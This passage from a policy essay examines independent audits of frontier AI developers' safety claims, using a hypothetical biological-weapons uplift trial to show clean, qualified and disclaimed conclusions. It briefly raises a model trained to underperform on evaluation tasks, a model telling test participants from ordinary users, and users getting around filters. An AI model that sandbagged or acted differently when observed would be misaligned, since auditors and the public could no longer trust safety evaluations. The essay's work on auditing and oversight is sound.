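A level 3 auditor may examine anything, and reconciles the company's computing power with its known uses, so a large secret training run should leave a gap in the records. But a company could deceive the auditor by corrupting the monitoring that produces those records. Level 4 auditors therefore test the monitoring by attacking it. Several separately chosen teams also inspect the hardware and offer rewards to whistleblowers, to find even fairly small hidden training runs. Only level 4 is meant to rule out material deception, because only level 4 auditors plan for a company that takes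 every chance to cheat. Even so, someone could invent a form of evasion nobody has anticipated. Brundage and colleagues judged level 4 infeasible in early 2026 and thought it might be ready in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

Level 1 corresponds roughly to limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues equate level 2 with reasonable assurance. The level 2 comparison seems generous, because a level 2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Reasonable assurance covers fraud as well as honest mistakes, and the rules don't allow an accountant to make that assumption about a finance director.

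The levels could also give developers a way around a scope limitation. Suppose a developer agrees to a level 2 audit and then refuses to hand over its logs. The auditor could drop to level 1 and publish a conclusion without reservations, and readers would never learn of the refusal. To prevent this, international rules stop financial auditors from turning an audit into a review, and AI auditors need the same rule.

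### A claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its model "does not materially help non-experts make a biological weapon". It gives the auditor the results of a trial in which 800 volunteers without biology training planned a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Of the 400 who could use the model and the internet, 60 succeeded (15%), compared with 40 of the 400 who had only the internet (10%). The developer withholds its training records and the results of the same trial with a stronger version of the model that it uses internally.

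The auditor and the developer agreed beforehand that a rise of 10 percentage points would be material. The trial shows a rise of 5 points, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 9.6, so it supports the claim if the auditor can trust it. With the same percentages but only 40 people in each group, the range would run from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 19, which would be insufficient evidence even if the developer were fully open.

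The auditor's conclusion could take one of three forms:

| Conclusion | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Clean | In our opinion, the model does not materially help non-experts make a biological weapon, measured against the agreed limit. |
| Qualified | Except for the possible effects of the missing training records, in our opinion the model does not materially help non-experts make a biological weapon. Without these records, we could not determine whether training had made the model less helpful in the trial than in ordinary use. |
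| Disclaimed | We do not express an opinion on the claim. The developer withheld its training records and the results from a stronger internal version, and we could not obtain sufficient evidence in another way. |

The auditor can only issue a disclaimer. The training records could show that the developer had taught the model to do badly on the trial's tasks, which would make the whole trial worthless. The stronger version is the most likely to exceed the limit, and readers could easily take "its model" to include it. Both gaps in the evidence are therefore pervasive. The auditor cannot reach an adverse conclusion because it has no evidence that the claim is false.

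The auditor could say more if the claim were narrower or there were more evidence. In this table, the narrow claim covers only the public version, with its filters, on 1 June, and all the evidence the auditor obtains is favourable.

| Evidence the auditor has | Claim about all the developer's models | Claim about the public version on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's trial results | Disclaimer | Disclaimer |
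| The same, plus the auditor's own trial of the public version | Disclaimer | Qualified, for the missing training records |
| The same, plus the training records | Disclaimer | Clean |
| The same, plus full evidence on the internal version | Clean | Clean |

The auditor's own trial helps because a model would have trouble telling well-disguised volunteers from ordinary users. The third row assumes that the internal version is a different model. If it is the public model without filters, its results also matter to the narrow claim, because some users will get around the filters.

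An auditor giving only limited assurance might accept a signed statement about training instead of the training records. But if the developer had withheld the most relevant results, a report that nothing had come to the auditor's attention would mislead readers.

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105. But under those standards, a refusal can lead to a disclaimer or a resignation, not to an adverse opinion. An auditor would still be justified in being suspicious of an AI developer that refuses, because the developer has the internal results and could let the auditor read them in its offices.

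### What "material" would mean

A qualified conclusion is useful only if readers know what threshold the auditor used. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit before tax. AI auditors have no equivalent, and the choice of threshold can decide the result. In the trial, the volunteers' success rate rose by an estimated 5 percentage points, a relative increase of 50%. That best estimate was below the agreed limit of 10 points, but it would have exceeded a limit set at a 25% relative increase.

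A limit of ten percentage points may also be far too lax. If 200 people seriously tried to make a weapon, a rise of five points would mean ten more successes, any of which could kill a great many people. A sensible limit for this claim depends on how many people are likely to try and how much harm each could do, and the trial cannot measure either.

Current laws and proposals mostly let developers set the standards they are audited against. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether its controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group. A developer with a vague framework will find that test easy to pass. The White House accord has the same weakness because the outside auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended", in the words of the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

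The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further by requiring an independent organisation to determine that a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to meet "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports this part of the bill. Someone would still have to decide what level is acceptable, and it should not be the auditor or the developer.

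Even with an agreed limit, a qualification about safety would be harder to use than one about money. A lender who reads that an auditor could not verify €3 million of stock can subtract that amount and see what is left, but there is no similar way to adjust a trial result for missing training records. An AI auditor should therefore explain what the missing evidence could have changed, for example that the true rise might be well above 10 points if training had distorted the trial.

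### Leaving in public

When a listed company's auditor resigns, the company must announce it. American rules also require the next auditor to ask the previous one about management's integrity and any disagreements before accepting the work. The client has to permit this conversation, and a refusal is a warning sign. When an evaluator stops working with an AI developer, there may be no announcement, and the next evaluator may not ask the previous one what happened. For instance, a company could have left METR's four-company review without outsiders knowing it had taken part.

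A public list of current audits would solve part of this. Brundage and colleagues propose a live tracker that would show each developer's lead auditor and latest conclusions, so readers would notice if an auditor's name disappeared. The contract should also let a departing auditor publish a short notice, exempt from any confidentiality clause, giving the date, the claim under examination and the kinds of evidence the developer refused to provide. For the biological weapons claim, the notice could say this without revealing a trade secret: "We withdrew on 3 September because the developer would not show us its training records or its results for a stronger model."

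Auditors may also fear a lawsuit if such a notice damages the developer's business. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith audits that follow agreed practices. The safe harbour would need limits, because an auditor immune from all claims has less reason to be careful.

A resignation gives an auditor leverage only if the developer needs a replacement, and at present developers usually don't. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. A developer covered by the requirement would then have to replace an auditor that resigned or break the law.

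But the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A listed company that cannot file audited accounts may be delisted, which is a far stronger reason to give the auditor what they ask for.

Replacement auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. Until more auditors are available, an auditor who is refused evidence will usually help readers more by staying to publish a disclaimer than by resigning.

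### Correcting a safety claim

A company can restate its accounts because they cover a fixed period and follow known rules. The claim "Our models are safe" covers no fixed period and follows no known rules, so nobody could show that it was wrong on the day it appeared. For a developer to be able to restate a safety claim, the claim would need to name the model version, the filters, the test, the limit and the date. Readers could then tell a claim that was false in June from one that was true in June but overtaken by a new release in September. Anthropic's filing of November 2026, which relied on what the company expected from future models, probably updated a claim that had been true when it was made.

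The developer should also have a duty to correct its error. American listed companies that conclude investors can no longer rely on earlier financial statements must announce this within four business days, but that rule does not cover safety reports. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general enforces it. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and most restatements correct mistakes of that kind.

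Securities law offers another route for developers that sell shares to the public. Under Rule 10b-5, a company may not make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of its securities, or omit a material fact if doing so makes its statements misleading. American courts generally expect a company to correct a statement that was false when made, but they disagree about whether it must update one that was true at the time.

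If our developer were publicly listed and its internal results showed a rise of 30 points, the claim about "its model" could well be a misleading half-truth. A rival with the same results that published nothing would face less legal risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. Developers' lawyers may therefore advise them to make fewer and vaguer safety claims, unless another law requires specific ones.

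Securities law is also a poor fit because it protects investors rather than the public. Investors who sue must generally show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. A safety failure that threatens the public but not the share price may never reach a court. A better rule would require the developer to correct any material error in a published safety claim within days, send the correction to everyone who received the original, and answer to a regulator if it failed to do either.

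### Conclusions that expire

An audit opinion on an AI model goes out of date when the model changes, unlike an opinion on last year's accounts, which stays true or false. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases. If a yearly opinion on a model became obsolete at the next release, readers would have no current opinion for about 255 days, or 70% of the year.

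Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors list the conditions on which a conclusion depends and withdraw or downgrade the conclusion when a condition fails. The narrow conclusion about biological weapons might lapse if the developer released a new version, weakened the filters or connected the model to laboratory software, and after six months in any case. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small update did, the auditor would never finish and readers would start to ignore the warnings.

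Gomez and colleagues point out that some kinds of assurance go out of date faster than others. Test results for a model go out of date quickly as people find new ways round its safeguards, while findings about who may approve a release can last much longer. Auditing the company's decision-making every year and running new tests on each major model would therefore make better use of scarce auditors than repeating the whole audit each time.

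An expiry date on an audit conclusion is particularly useful when the developer is unwilling to cooperate. Suppose the developer must confirm every month that the conditions still hold, and let the auditor check. If it stops replying, the conclusion lapses without the auditor having to prove that anything changed, so delay harms the developer. Readers should still learn whether a conclusion lapsed or was restated, because only a restatement means that it was found to be wrong.

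### Standards and an overseer

Several groups are writing rules for evaluators, and most of these rules are voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and AVERI, has published a standard called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on the result and protects their freedom to choose their methods. Brundage and colleagues also propose that watchdogs use it to check whether a report names the evaluator and states the limits on access and publication. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has issued guidance for outside evaluators. NIST has outlined a general standard on testing AI but does not expect it to prescribe particular methods.

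California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, will allow only registered auditors to audit the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law, starting in 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and their reports must describe the audit's limitations, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for organisations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

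These laws do not require developers to hire an auditor, but SB 813 gives them a reason to. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, though according to Mondaq the meaning of this is unclear. A court should not give a developer credit for an audit if the auditor disclaimed an opinion because the developer withheld evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and giving credit for such an audit is one way that could happen.

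Registration alone will not show whether auditors do good work. Brundage and colleagues want tiered accreditation for individuals and firms, with specialist qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. They also want an overseer, modelled on the PCAOB, that would have government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation. Manheim, Martin and colleagues also argue for boards that set audit standards.

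The overseer could give a second team the same evidence and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. It could also rule on disputed redactions and investigate why an auditor left. Those powers would help readers more than another set of principles would, although PCAOB inspectors still find careless audits more than twenty years after the board was created.

### Would strict auditors lose their access?

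Developers that volunteer for reviews can stop volunteering. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says its members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate". If evaluators disclaimed an opinion whenever a developer withheld something important, the developer might invite a less demanding evaluator, or none. Even though METR did its early reviews on weak terms, they led Anthropic to correct several claims.

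This argument supports doing limited work, but it is a poor reason to call that work an audit. An evaluator can accept narrow access and report narrow findings without giving an opinion on the full claim. Evaluators could also adopt a common rule on disclaimers, so that developers would gain nothing by looking for a more lenient evaluator. Some developers would still withdraw, and the public would lose information. Only a legal duty such as the one in Illinois can fully prevent that.

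A more awkward objection is that auditors whom the developer chooses and pays will rarely resign or disclaim an opinion. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A specialist firm with six equal clients would get almost 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits, and there are not many more than six frontier developers.

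The best remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor. Insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could provide the money, and Brundage and colleagues would require a source other than the developer at level 3. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on which model works best, but cite an experiment on pollution audits in India. Researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Payment is only part of the problem in AI, however, because METR, which takes no money from developers for its reviews, still depends on them for access.

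Partial reviews also inform people. A reader who learns that 15% of volunteers succeeded with the public model knows more than one who reads only that the auditor gave no opinion. Accountants already have a suitable format, the agreed-upon procedures report, which describes what they did and found but gives no assurance. An auditor of the biological weapons claim could publish the trial results in such a report, with a list of what the developer withheld, and decline to say whether the claim is true. The developer could then quote the 15% figure but could not honestly say that the claim had passed an audit.
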